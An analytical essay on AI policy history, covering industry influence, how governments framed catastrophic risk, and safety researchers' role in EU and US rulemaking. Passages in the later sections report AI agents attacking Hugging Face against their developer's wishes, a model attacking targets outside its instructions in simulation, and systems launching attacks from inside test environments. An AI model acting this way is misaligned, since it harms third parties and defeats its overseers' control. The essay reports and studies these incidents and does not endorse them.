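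Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards, so the industry has spent on both sides, but the known pledges to oppose strict state laws are several times larger. Leading the Future favours a single national framework over state laws, which isn't the same as wanting no rules. Still, people who hoped to profit from strict rules probably wouldn't start by trying to defeat a legislator who wrote some. Brockman was also spending his own money, and his views needn't match OpenAI's, which may be why the company could endorse the RAISE Act while its president funded a campaign against the act's sponsor.

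### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024, in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers defined capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so it isn't capture when a company asks for a good rule and gets it.

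The experts were asked which channels of influence mattered in AI policy, and the number of interviews that mentioned each was:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as framing AI as a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information governments see | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
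| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts interviewed feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three suggested that companies might use AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it. One said that developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully, so keeping competitors out wasn't yet their goal. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees also didn't think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

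These are counts of opinions, and the researchers showed the experts a list of channels before asking about them, which may have prompted some answers. The first expert's reason no longer applies, because the companies' products have sold much better since 2024. The point about training costs still holds for frontier models but not for a small company that builds hiring software.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 articles published around the EU's final negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 instances of regulatory capture. The most common kinds were narratives that present regulation as unnecessary or excessive, such as "regulation stifles innovation", and companies evading existing laws or disputing what they require. This fits the fear of weak rules, but the articles reflect what journalists noticed,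 and a company can repeat a slogan without changing the rules.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Businesses would be expected to cite the most if they were overwhelming officials with technical material, so the study found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control what regulators know. But it couldn't cover private meetings, and a company with unpublished knowledge of its own model has less need to cite other sources.

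*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and have more often exploited rules that already existed. It sees a greater risk that a central AI regulator would fall under the influence of groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies. A small example comes from trucking, where American drivers must put warning triangles on the road when a lorry breaks down. A driverless lorry can't do this, and according to Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, some unions insist on keeping the rule.

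### Who has to comply

Rules with fixed costs tend to favour large companies. Frazier reports that Fortune 500 companies spent about $16 million each to comply with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, and medium-sized businesses about $3 million, though he gives no source. Joining the Fortune 500 takes roughly $7 billion in revenue, so $16 million is at most about 0.23% of a Fortune 500 company's revenue. For a medium-sized company with revenue of $300 million, $3 million is 1%, a share more than four times as large.

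Better evidence comes from the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, who tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. In the week after GDPR enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small ones, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Overall, these effects had faded by the end of the year, but they persisted among advertising suppliers. An early rule can therefore help the largest companies even if they didn't ask for it.

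The frontier laws mostly avoid favouring large companies through compliance costs, because their thresholds exempt small companies. The laws on present harms can reach small companies too. New York City's audit rule can apply to a small employer as well as a bank, and the EU's high-risk duties can fall on a start-up with a single product. If compliance costs have favoured large companies, the effect would most likely come from these laws, but nobody seems to have measured it. New York City's law may be too weakly enforced to have cost companies much, and most of the EU's high-risk duties haven't started yet.

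Whatever the thresholds, large companies are likely to have more influence over standards because they can afford to send engineers to a standards committee for years, and start-ups usually can't. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles" around any agency that lacked its own scientific expertise. The EU's small unit for evaluating models may face the same problem.

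### How to find out

Europe will offer the first good test of whether the rules harm the largest companies' rivals. Researchers could record what companies of different sizes spend on the high-risk duties, and compare how many start-ups enter hiring software with how many enter a similar market that the Act doesn't cover. In the United States, they could check whether developers cluster just below the frontier laws' thresholds of $500 million in revenue and 10^26 operations. Clustering would suggest that companies find the duties expensive enough to avoid, while its absence would support the expert who thought such costs trivial.

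To trace influence over the text, researchers would have to compare drafts with everything companies sent to officials, including messages from companies that wanted the opposite. Most of the OpenAI documents became public only because a journalist asked for them. California's legislature publishes successive versions of its bills, but it isn't obliged to publish every message behind a change. Interviews with the staff who made the amendments could show which requests changed their minds and which they would have granted anyway.

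## Did policymakers misread catastrophic risk?

The researchers who wanted to keep quiet about catastrophic risk expected officials to dismiss it, take it as a reason to build the technology first, or base rules on a crude understanding of it. Governments have now published enough about AI to check all three predictions.

An official who thinks people worried about catastrophic risk are afraid of conscious robots has misread them, while one who follows their argument but thinks the danger is thirty years away disagrees with them. A better explanation might correct the misreading but probably won't change the mind of the official who disagrees.

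### What officials dismissed in 2016

The White House's October 2016 report is the obvious example of policymakers dismissing catastrophic risk, but the passages that MIRI reprinted show that the National Science and Technology Council had the argument roughly right. The council wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It also described AI systems that design better systems, which design better ones still, until people can no longer understand or control them and might at worst become extinct.

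The council reasoned that in the near to medium term the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not fears of catastrophic risk were justified. The government should address existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on longer-term capabilities. That reasoning fails if some early step is worth taking only because the fears might be right. Requiring developers to report the training of very powerful systems would be such a step, though almost no such training was happening in 2016.

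The council's weaker premise was that general AI was "at least decades" away. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, then 24 years off. "Decades" fairly describes the middle of those forecasts, but the council treated the middle as a minimum. HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence* similarly accepted the council's logic but not its assumption that the concerns were long-term. Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the mistake had led to weak recommendations on openness.

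MIRI had advised against broad regulation, so it had little to object to, and it called the result "very promising". One reply to the White House's request for comments misread the risk. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI assume machines can become sentient, but MIRI's argument was about systems that pursue the wrong objective, which doesn't require sentience. The council didn't repeat his mistake.

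The council also recorded what researchers would count as signs that general AI was approaching: success at broader and less structured tasks, a single method replacing several separate ones, and progress on problems such as transfer learning, which means applying what a system has learned to something new. Large language models had arguably shown the last two signs by 2023. That October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Policy seems to have changed as evidence arrived, although different officials were in charge by then and the fame of ChatGPT probably influenced them more than the council's list did.

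Britain's House of Commons Science and Technology Committee said it was "too soon" for sector-wide regulation, but added in the same sentence that careful scrutiny must begin immediately. The committee had noted that policymakers tend to examine new technologies too late to influence them. It also quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever."

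The committee's main proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Researchers on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge had suggested something similar, modelled on Baroness Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. The committee had therefore listened to people who worried about catastrophe, though it spent more of its report on skills and funding.

The claim that policymakers dismissed catastrophic risk fits 2025 somewhat better. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes policymakers as inclined to see such concerns as overblown, and as having moved away from them at that year's Paris summit. Brookings approved of this for the time being, because resources were limited and other risks seemed more urgent, but it wanted officials to understand the threat.

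### Power as a reason for speed

The prediction about racing has been much more accurate, at least in the United States. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that AI could "reshape the global balance of power". He treated this as a reason to hurry, concluding that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

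The White House also argued for waiting, describing AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In 2016 Karnofsky wanted to delay regulation because AI at the time did little harm, and Flynn wanted to give researchers time to work out which policies would help. The White House wanted to delay it so that American companies could move faster.

The officials who wrote the plan were aware of the dangers. They admitted that the inner workings of the most capable systems are "poorly understood" and called for research on controlling them. They expected that such systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and other weapons, and they told a government centre to test for this. They also wanted federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, and they wanted this requirement enforced rather than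 left to promises.

The White House wanted research on control mainly because armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. The White House plan's section on risks from frontier models covers weapons, cyberattacks and security flaws, but not the possibility that a model might act against its own developer. Someone who read only that section would prepare for hostile people using AI, but not for AI that nobody controls.

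It is much harder to show that safety warnings caused the racing. The best evidence comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission took very powerful AI seriously and concluded that the United States should build it first, much as the quiet researchers had feared. But AI companies had also been promoting AGI to officials, so we can't tell from the recommendation whom the commissioners had listened to.

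Military and commercial news would probably have been enough to make governments pursue AI quickly, even without warnings about loss of control. In 2017, China's AI plan and Putin's remarks described AI as a source of national strength. In 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release, the United States justified its chip export controls by citing the threat from China's armed forces. In 2025, the White House gave economic and military reasons for speed and cited no warning about loss of control.

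Britain is a useful comparison because its government heard these warnings at length in 2023 and responded with an international summit and an institute to test models, rather than a crash programme to build AGI. But Britain was probably also less tempted to race for AGI because it had little chance of winning.

### New names for the safety institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Many people took the removal of "safety" from both names as a sign that governments had stopped caring about the danger.

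The details of the British change don't support that reading. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would stop working on bias and freedom of speech but continue working on what the government called the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said its work "won't change". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. So the change was a bigger setback for people worried about present harms than for those worried about catastrophe.

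Kyle described the risks differently to different audiences. The public announcement dealt with criminals and hostile states that might use AI. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might also come "from the models themselves", citing an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He said that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks and that the country could not safely ignore them. Kyle evidently understood the argument about loss of control but chose to lead with crime and growth. Fortune (2025) thought his public remarks about unleashing AI sounded much like the American line.

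The new names may still matter over time. An institute with "security" in its title will find it easier to hire experts on terrorism and hacking, and ministers will ask it about those subjects. If it stopped studying how models behave when nobody is misusing them, the new framing would be locked in. In 2026 the institute was still doing such work. According to The Next Web, it tested GPT-6 Astra before release and reported in September that, in simulation, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its instructions.

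### Did officials regulate a caricature?

By September 2023, superintelligence had come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign-policy think tank, argued that claims that superintelligence was imminent were speculative and could misdirect policy. It noted that leaders were considering steps as dramatic as creating a new international AI agency, and that the upcoming British summit would focus on safety instead of democracy, privacy or work.

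The summit's outcome was much more careful than Carnegie feared. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They promised to cooperate on understanding the risks, but they created no agency and left each country to choose its own rules.

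Official descriptions of loss of control have been fairly accurate since then:

| Official text | What officials thought could happen | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | A powerful model evades human control by deceiving people | Binding until Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Models cause harm through unintended problems of control | None |
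| Kyle's letter, February 2025 | Models themselves become a source of risk | None |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | People lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model | Voluntary, as one way to comply with the AI Act |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | A model evades the control of its developer or user | Binding |

None of these officials wrote about sentience or robot armies, and safety researchers would recognise their own concerns in the table. The prediction that officials would regulate a caricature of the risks therefore looks wrong so far. But describing risks accurately is easier than acting on them. Only the American order and SB 53 put direct legal duties on developers, and a new president cancelled the order after 15 months.

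Legislators also made a subtler mistake in SB 53. They seem to have expected the first serious incident to look like a disaster, and the law's reporting rules may not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, although agents were clearly acting against their developer's wishes.

### After agents broke into real systems

According to Leicht, in *Locked Down*, an essay written after the attack, control over American AI policy was moving from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. He describes several steps, though he doesn't say which of them the attack prompted:

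- Officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to a restricted programme called Project Glasswing, and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models.
- When the administration felt left out of decisions on Anthropic's Fable 5, it imposed export controls that took the model off the market. It later accepted the release, after long negotiations over the filters that make the model refuse dangerous requests.
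- Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, gave the National Security Agency the job of defining which models concern national security. Companies would voluntarily show new models to the government, which would have four weeks to consider them.
- The White House declined to publish its planned framework on access to frontier models and AI risks.

Leicht was arguing against concentrated power, so he had reason to stress the overreach. He also thought the risks were real and some government control was inevitable. In his account, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent got involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, fought the first version of the order but won only a short delay and less time for the government's reviews. Officials who dislike regulation can evidently change course quickly when a risk worries people they listen to.

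But these measures mostly control who can use a model. They would help if the danger were a criminal who buys access or a foreign government that steals the model. A government review four weeks before release would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the model internally. Leicht says Anthropic's systems have also launched attacks from inside the UK AI Security Institute's test environments, so governments that test models earlier will take on some of the danger.

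American officials came closest to the misreading that safety researchers feared when they saw AI systems act without instruction and responded with tools designed for weapons and spies. The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents fit the problem better.

Leicht suggests the National Transportation Safety Board as an American equivalent, since it investigates crashes and can demand documents but can't regulate anyone. He also thinks Congress should pass something soon, because legislators who act in the middle of a crisis tend to give the president more power. Axios reported that in September Senator Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack.

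The two biggest rivals in the race also began to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Reuters reported. On 26 September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He apparently saw no contradiction between talking to China about accidents and trying to beat it, and the two may be compatible, since the United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline throughout most of their arms race.

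### Telling misreading from disagreement

An official's conclusion doesn't show whether he understood the argument. Trump's refusal to slow down would be a misreading if he didn't grasp that a developer might lose control of its own model, but not if he understood that risk and judged that China winning would be worse.

Comparing an official's proposed remedy with the danger he describes can help show whether he misread the risk. The National Science and Technology Council thought the danger was distant and asked for research, which matches that view. An official who thinks the danger is unauthorised use should want access controls. If he says that models may escape their developers' control but still proposes only access controls, either he has missed something or he has another reason he hasn't given.

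Surveys could help show whether legislators misunderstood catastrophic risk, but asking how concerned they are about AI isn't enough. A legislator who is "very concerned" may be thinking of deepfakes, job losses or extinction. Researchers could instead ask legislators to explain in their own words how AI might cause a catastrophe, how likely they think it is, and what would change their minds. People who worry about catastrophe could then grade the explanations without seeing the likelihood estimates. Legislators who explained the argument well but rated the risk low would have understood it and disagreed. If most couldn't explain it, researchers who kept quiet would have been right to expect officials to misunderstand them, though perhaps partly because they had kept quiet.

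It is too late to run such a survey for the period before the Hugging Face attack, but hearing transcripts from 2023 onwards would allow a rough comparison. Internal papers would be better. If the White House framework covers what models do inside the companies that build them, then American officials understood the July attack better than their public measures suggest.

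## Did safety researchers' absence leave the framing to others?

If officials misunderstood catastrophic risk, part of the reason may be that the people who understood it best stayed away. Klevanoff predicted in 2017 that if AI strategists didn't write AI policy, less careful people would. But many safety researchers talked to governments throughout this period, so it is unclear how absent they were.

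### Who took part between 2016 and 2022

A researcher can advise officials without proposing a law, and a funder can train future advisers without saying anything to officials at all. The main examples are these:

| Year | Who | What they did | Did they ask for binding rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | Answered a White House request for comments | No, it advised against broad regulation |
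| 2016 | Oxford and Cambridge researchers on existential risk | Suggested a standing commission on AI to British MPs | No |
| 2018 | Researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere | Published a report on malicious uses of AI | No, they urged officials to work with researchers |
| 2018–19 | Jaan Tallinn and Thomas Metzinger | Sat on the EU's expert group on AI | Metzinger did |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington | No |
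| 2021 | Future of Life Institute | Commented on the proposed EU AI Act | Yes |
| 2022 | Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley | Proposed ways for a US government risk framework to cover catastrophes | No, the framework is voluntary |

Most safety researchers spoke publicly but held back from proposing laws. The Future of Life Institute was an early exception, publishing an open letter in 2015 that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

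Safety was already on the White House's agenda in 2016. When it asked for public comments on AI, it listed "safety and control issues for AI" among the topics, as MIRI recorded when it published its reply. The White House received 161 responses, according to OSTP's *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). MIRI's staff also attended the White House workshop on safety and control, according to a Future of Life Institute newsletter (2016). People who thought the danger was imaginary replied too. Castro and New (2016), in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, warned officials not to give in to "alarmist narratives" about a threat to humanity. If MIRI had not replied, officials would have had less to set against that warning.

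Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET is the clearest case of building capacity. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and run a research agency for the US intelligence services. He moved to the White House in 2021 and became head of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, in 2022. CSET studied the supply chain for advanced chips and recommended export controls on chip-making equipment in January 2021. The United States imposed such controls in October 2022, though the government also had military reasons for them. A funder that thought it too early to recommend AI laws had therefore paid for some of the analysis behind a major AI policy. But that policy treated AI as a contest with China, a framing many safety researchers had hoped to avoid.

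Safety researchers were also scarce. Muehlhauser estimated in 2021 that only a few thousand people shared Open Philanthropy's priority on the very long-run future. He based this on about 6,500 active effective altruists, 40% of whom ranked it first, or 2,600 people. Far fewer had any government experience. Most of Open Philanthropy's money for AI governance had gone to people who, as far as he knew, didn't share that priority. So even if the field had wanted to lobby in 2018, it might not have found enough lobbyists.

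The American risk framework is the best example of early technical work that officials may have used. Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, to produce a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The final version, from January 2023, advises developers to stop work safely if "catastrophic risks are present". Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending then named the framework as one that companies could follow as part of a legal defence. Nobody has shown that the Berkeley researchers were responsible for the sentence about catastrophic risks, and companies could ignore the advice.

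### Inside the EU's expert group

Safety advocates did take part in the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, created in June 2018. Its 52 members included Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. The group's first job was to write non-binding ethics guidelines.

In a December 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) included a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns". Its examples were AI with subjective experience, AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The members wrote that such developments might be very unlikely but could do very great harm, and recommended spending money to reduce the uncertainty. They also said that the subsection was "highly controversial" and that they hadn't agreed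 on it.

The final guidelines of April 2019 kept only a short paragraph calling for regular assessment of long-term concerns, without naming any. A footnote adds that some people count superintelligence and similar possibilities among these concerns, while many others think them unrealistic.

*No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, gives Metzinger's account of the drafting. The article counts 26 members from companies and their lobby groups, 10 from consumer and civil-rights organisations, and only 4 ethics experts. Metzinger and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando drew up a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Industry members pressed the group to delete the term, and it did.

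Industry members don't seem to have been the main opponents of the subsection on long-term risks. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the subsection stayed. The article doesn't quote either of them or give their reasons. But the account fits *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission. She recalls that members argued about general AI until the last hour of the last meeting, and that the split often wasn't between industry and everyone else. As coordinator she had some reason to play down industry's influence, but Metzinger's side says much the same about this split.

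Smuha also reports that most members accepted in principle that assessing long-term risks was important. They disagreed about whether general AI and artificial moral agents were risks at all. The draft may have made that disagreement worse by putting conscious machines next to self-improving ones. Metzinger thought conscious AI might suffer, and he had proposed a ban on research that could create it. A sceptic who thought conscious machines were absurd could easily have dismissed the worry about losing control too.

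The group adopted the guidelines by consensus. Any member could have written a dissenting opinion, but Smuha notes that none did. Metzinger signed, then criticised the guidelines in the press as "a compromise of which I am not proud", though he still considered them the best document of their kind in the world, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He thought companies were using ethics debates to delay laws, and he told a conference of university leaders that universities should take the debate away from industry, Times Higher Education reported.

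The guidelines did not replace legislation, as companies may have hoped. In June 2019 the same group published policy recommendations that asked the Commission to consider making traceability, audits and advance checks mandatory for AI with a significant effect on people's lives. The Commission published its white paper on AI the following February. Two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission hadn't listened to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

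Several of the red lines returned in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Klöver and Fanta list four examples of red lines: research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by face, and AI that hides what it is. The proposal at least partly addressed the last three, but it left out autonomous weapons because the Act doesn't cover military AI. The long-term concerns did not return in 2021.

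One explanation is that the red lines had supporters outside the group. In January 2021, more than 60 civil-society organisations wrote to the Commission to ask for them. Another is that a legislator could turn a red line directly into a ban. The draft's passage on long-term risks contained only a call for attention and research, so even if Metzinger and Tallinn had kept the whole passage, the Commission would have had nothing to put in a law. This was a drawback of the decision not to propose rules, and taking part in the group couldn't make up for it.

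The safety researchers' earlier work got a similar reception. The draft lists the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute developed in 2017, among the sources for its own principles. Five of the 23 Asilomar principles concern long-term issues, including strict controls on AI that can improve itself. But the group relied on a survey that had sorted these and many other principles under broad headings such as "do no harm". Almost everyone could accept those headings, partly because they left out self-improving AI.

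### Who got general-purpose models into the Act?

From 2021, the Future of Life Institute argued that the EU AI Act should cover general-purpose systems. It had little success until June 2023, after ChatGPT's release, when the European Parliament adopted strong duties for developers of these systems.

The institute made the same argument before and after ChatGPT, so persistence alone can't explain why it succeeded in 2023. ChatGPT is the obvious difference, and its effect is visible in American lobbying. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 158 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2022 and 451 in 2023. Leicht also credits ChatGPT with opening the opportunity that safety groups tried to use.

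The institute helped keep the subject in the news with its March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act replied with their own letter. They shared some of the concerns, rejected the more alarming statements and called for an international summit on powerful AI.

After the December 2023 deal on the Act, an Open Philanthropy employee who had talked to about a dozen people working on European AI policy wrote in an online discussion that the pause letter had started a public conversation, which made officials more receptive when The Future Society, a quieter nonprofit, came to discuss policy. Another participant thought the field had neglected public campaigning, but the employee replied that it was far from clear that people should have moved to it from policy research or direct work in Brussels. The employee was writing quickly,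 disclaimed expertise on the subject and worked for a funder of AI safety, so the account is useful but weak evidence.

Safety groups weren't the only ones asking for such rules. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and dozens of other experts, including Timnit Gebru, argued that the Act should cover general-purpose AI because these systems were already causing harm. Parliament's list of risks that developers would have to reduce, including those to fundamental rights and the environment, seems closer to their concerns than to MIRI's.

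The wording changed over the following months. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published in May. In November the Bletchley Declaration warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and a recital in the final AI Act uses the same phrase. This is fairly good evidence that safety researchers influenced how the Act describes the risks. They may not have acted alone, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed the Center's statement.

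China provides a rough comparison. Its government also reacted quickly to chatbots, with rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, but those rules deal largely with political content and require output to respect "core socialist values". ChatGPT prompted governments in both China and Europe to write rules without determining what the rules covered. The two political systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much advocacy mattered in Europe. It does count against the idea that ChatGPT alone would have led to rules on loss of control.

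Safety researchers had the most direct influence on Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and loss of control became one of the risks that developers of the most capable models must consider. Six years earlier, Metzinger and Tallinn had failed to keep general AI in the main text of a voluntary guideline.

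### The complaint that safety funders had too much influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that the AI safety movement had a substantial presence in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that this network steered policymakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's links with OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that might gain if Congress required licences for powerful models.

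Two months later, Politico reported on RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND had advised the White House on President Biden's executive order, and the order's reporting requirement for developers was close to what safety groups wanted.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the fellowship existed to promote particular policies. Outside groups had paid for congressional fellows for decades. In December 2023 Politico found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting AI fellows in Congress through a programme run by a scientific society. The safety funders were therefore using an ordinary Washington method. It can still do harm, whoever the donor is, because a senator's constituents can't easily tell who pays the person drafting the senator's questions.

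The safety groups did have influence in Washington, but only briefly. The critics' most specific fear, that the fellows would bring about licences, didn't come true, and the reporting duty ended when Trump cancelled Biden's order.

The influence also looks smaller next to the technology industry's spending. The $55 million for CSET covered about five years, or $11 million a year. The lobbying monitors Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2023 that the industry spent €113 million a year on lobbying EU institutions alone. The comparison is loose, since CSET is a research centre and the companies lobby on many subjects besides AI. Some safety groups also had large donations, such as the cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021.

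Civil-society groups have continued to complain that catastrophic risk gets too much attention. AlgorithmWatch, which published the English version of Klöver and Fanta's article on the deleted red lines, takes long-term risks seriously but thinks current debates focus too much on "superintelligence" and general AI.

In December 2023, leaders of the House science committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans for AI safety research. They complained that much of the field's work was self-referential and hadn't faced enough criticism from outside experts. The Open Philanthropy employee rejected most of the committee's examples but was "very, very nervous" about winning quick victories with bad arguments.

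Leicht thinks this has already happened with biological weapons. Advocates used AI-designed pathogens to illustrate the danger to officials, and their caveats got lost in short meetings and press coverage. When later evidence suggested that the models of the time posed limited biological risk, the advocates lost credibility. In December 2024 he doubted that two years of campaigning had made comprehensive safety legislation much more likely by 2028, because medium-sized accidents would have raised awareness anyway. He added that his argument weakens if AI becomes dangerous in sudden jumps, without such accidents first.

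### What staying out cost

Something like Flynn's plan to prepare first and mobilise later happened in the United States. CSET opened in 2019, Open Philanthropy started a technology policy fellowship in 2021, and by 2023 there were people in government who could explain frontier models to senators. Klevanoff was too pessimistic about Washington in fearing that other people would fill every gap.

But people who train quietly don't get used to defending proposals in public. Muehlhauser's twelve ideas appeared in April 2023, and he wrote then that none had received enough scrutiny. If he or others had published rough versions in 2018, industry and rights groups could have criticized them while little was at stake. Missing those five years of criticism was probably the clearest drawback of abstaining. The quiet approach may also have made the influence look more sinister when journalists found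 it.

Safety researchers' absence probably did less harm in Europe than it first appears. They hadn't asked for rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission overlooked in 2021, but asking would probably have been hard, since half the expert group's members came from industry and some of its ethicists were hostile too. The Council's weak text of 2022 suggests that even a clear request would have had limited effect before the public had used a chatbot.

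Safety researchers' absence probably did almost no harm in the case of the American laws on AI in hiring. Safety groups seem to have taken little part in the Illinois law of 2019 or New York City's law of 2021, but they had no special knowledge of job interviews, and neither law prevented a later one on frontier models.

Nobody offered the Commission a workable rule for general-purpose models in 2019, so we can't know what effect one would have had. It might have sat unused until ChatGPT and then saved months of negotiation. Or it might have set a threshold based on the models of 2019, which would have covered almost every serious developer by 2023. Karnofsky's fear of premature rules and klevanoff's fear of missed chances both apply to this case, and we can't tell from it which of them was right.

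### Records that could settle part of the question

Governments have kept much of the evidence that researchers would need to answer this question. OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) collects the public responses in one file. The first, from the company Skymind, covers four of the White House's topics and leaves out safety and control. We can't conclude anything from one response, but a researcher could read all 161 and record who raised loss of control, what remedy they wanted and whether the final report adopted it.

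The same method would work on later consultations:

- The White House held a summit on AI with industry in May 2018, and in July a privacy group petitioned for a public comment process on AI policy (EPIC's *OSTP AI Petition*). That autumn the government asked for comments on its research strategy, and NITRD (2018), the office that coordinates federal computing research, published the replies.
- More than 500 people and organisations commented on the EU expert group's draft. The Commission published the comments of those who consented.
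- The Commission received more than 1,200 replies to its 2020 white paper and about 300 comments on its 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

The case that safety groups left the framing to others would be much stronger if they sent few comments in 2018 and 2020 while companies and rights groups sent many. If safety groups commented often and officials ignored them, absence wasn't the problem. A researcher could also check whether wording from a submission appears in the next draft, as the Bletchley phrase does in the AI Act. Different groups often ask for the same thing, so a match would be stronger evidence if the wording were unusual.

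Consultation files leave out private meetings and phone calls. Interviews with the Slovenian and French officials who drafted the Council's texts in 2021 and 2022 would help, since they know whose arguments reached them before ChatGPT's release. Advocates also know a good deal, but some have reasons not to share it. The Open Philanthropy employee wrote in 2023 that the increasingly adversarial climate limited how open the funder could be without undermining the groups it worked with.
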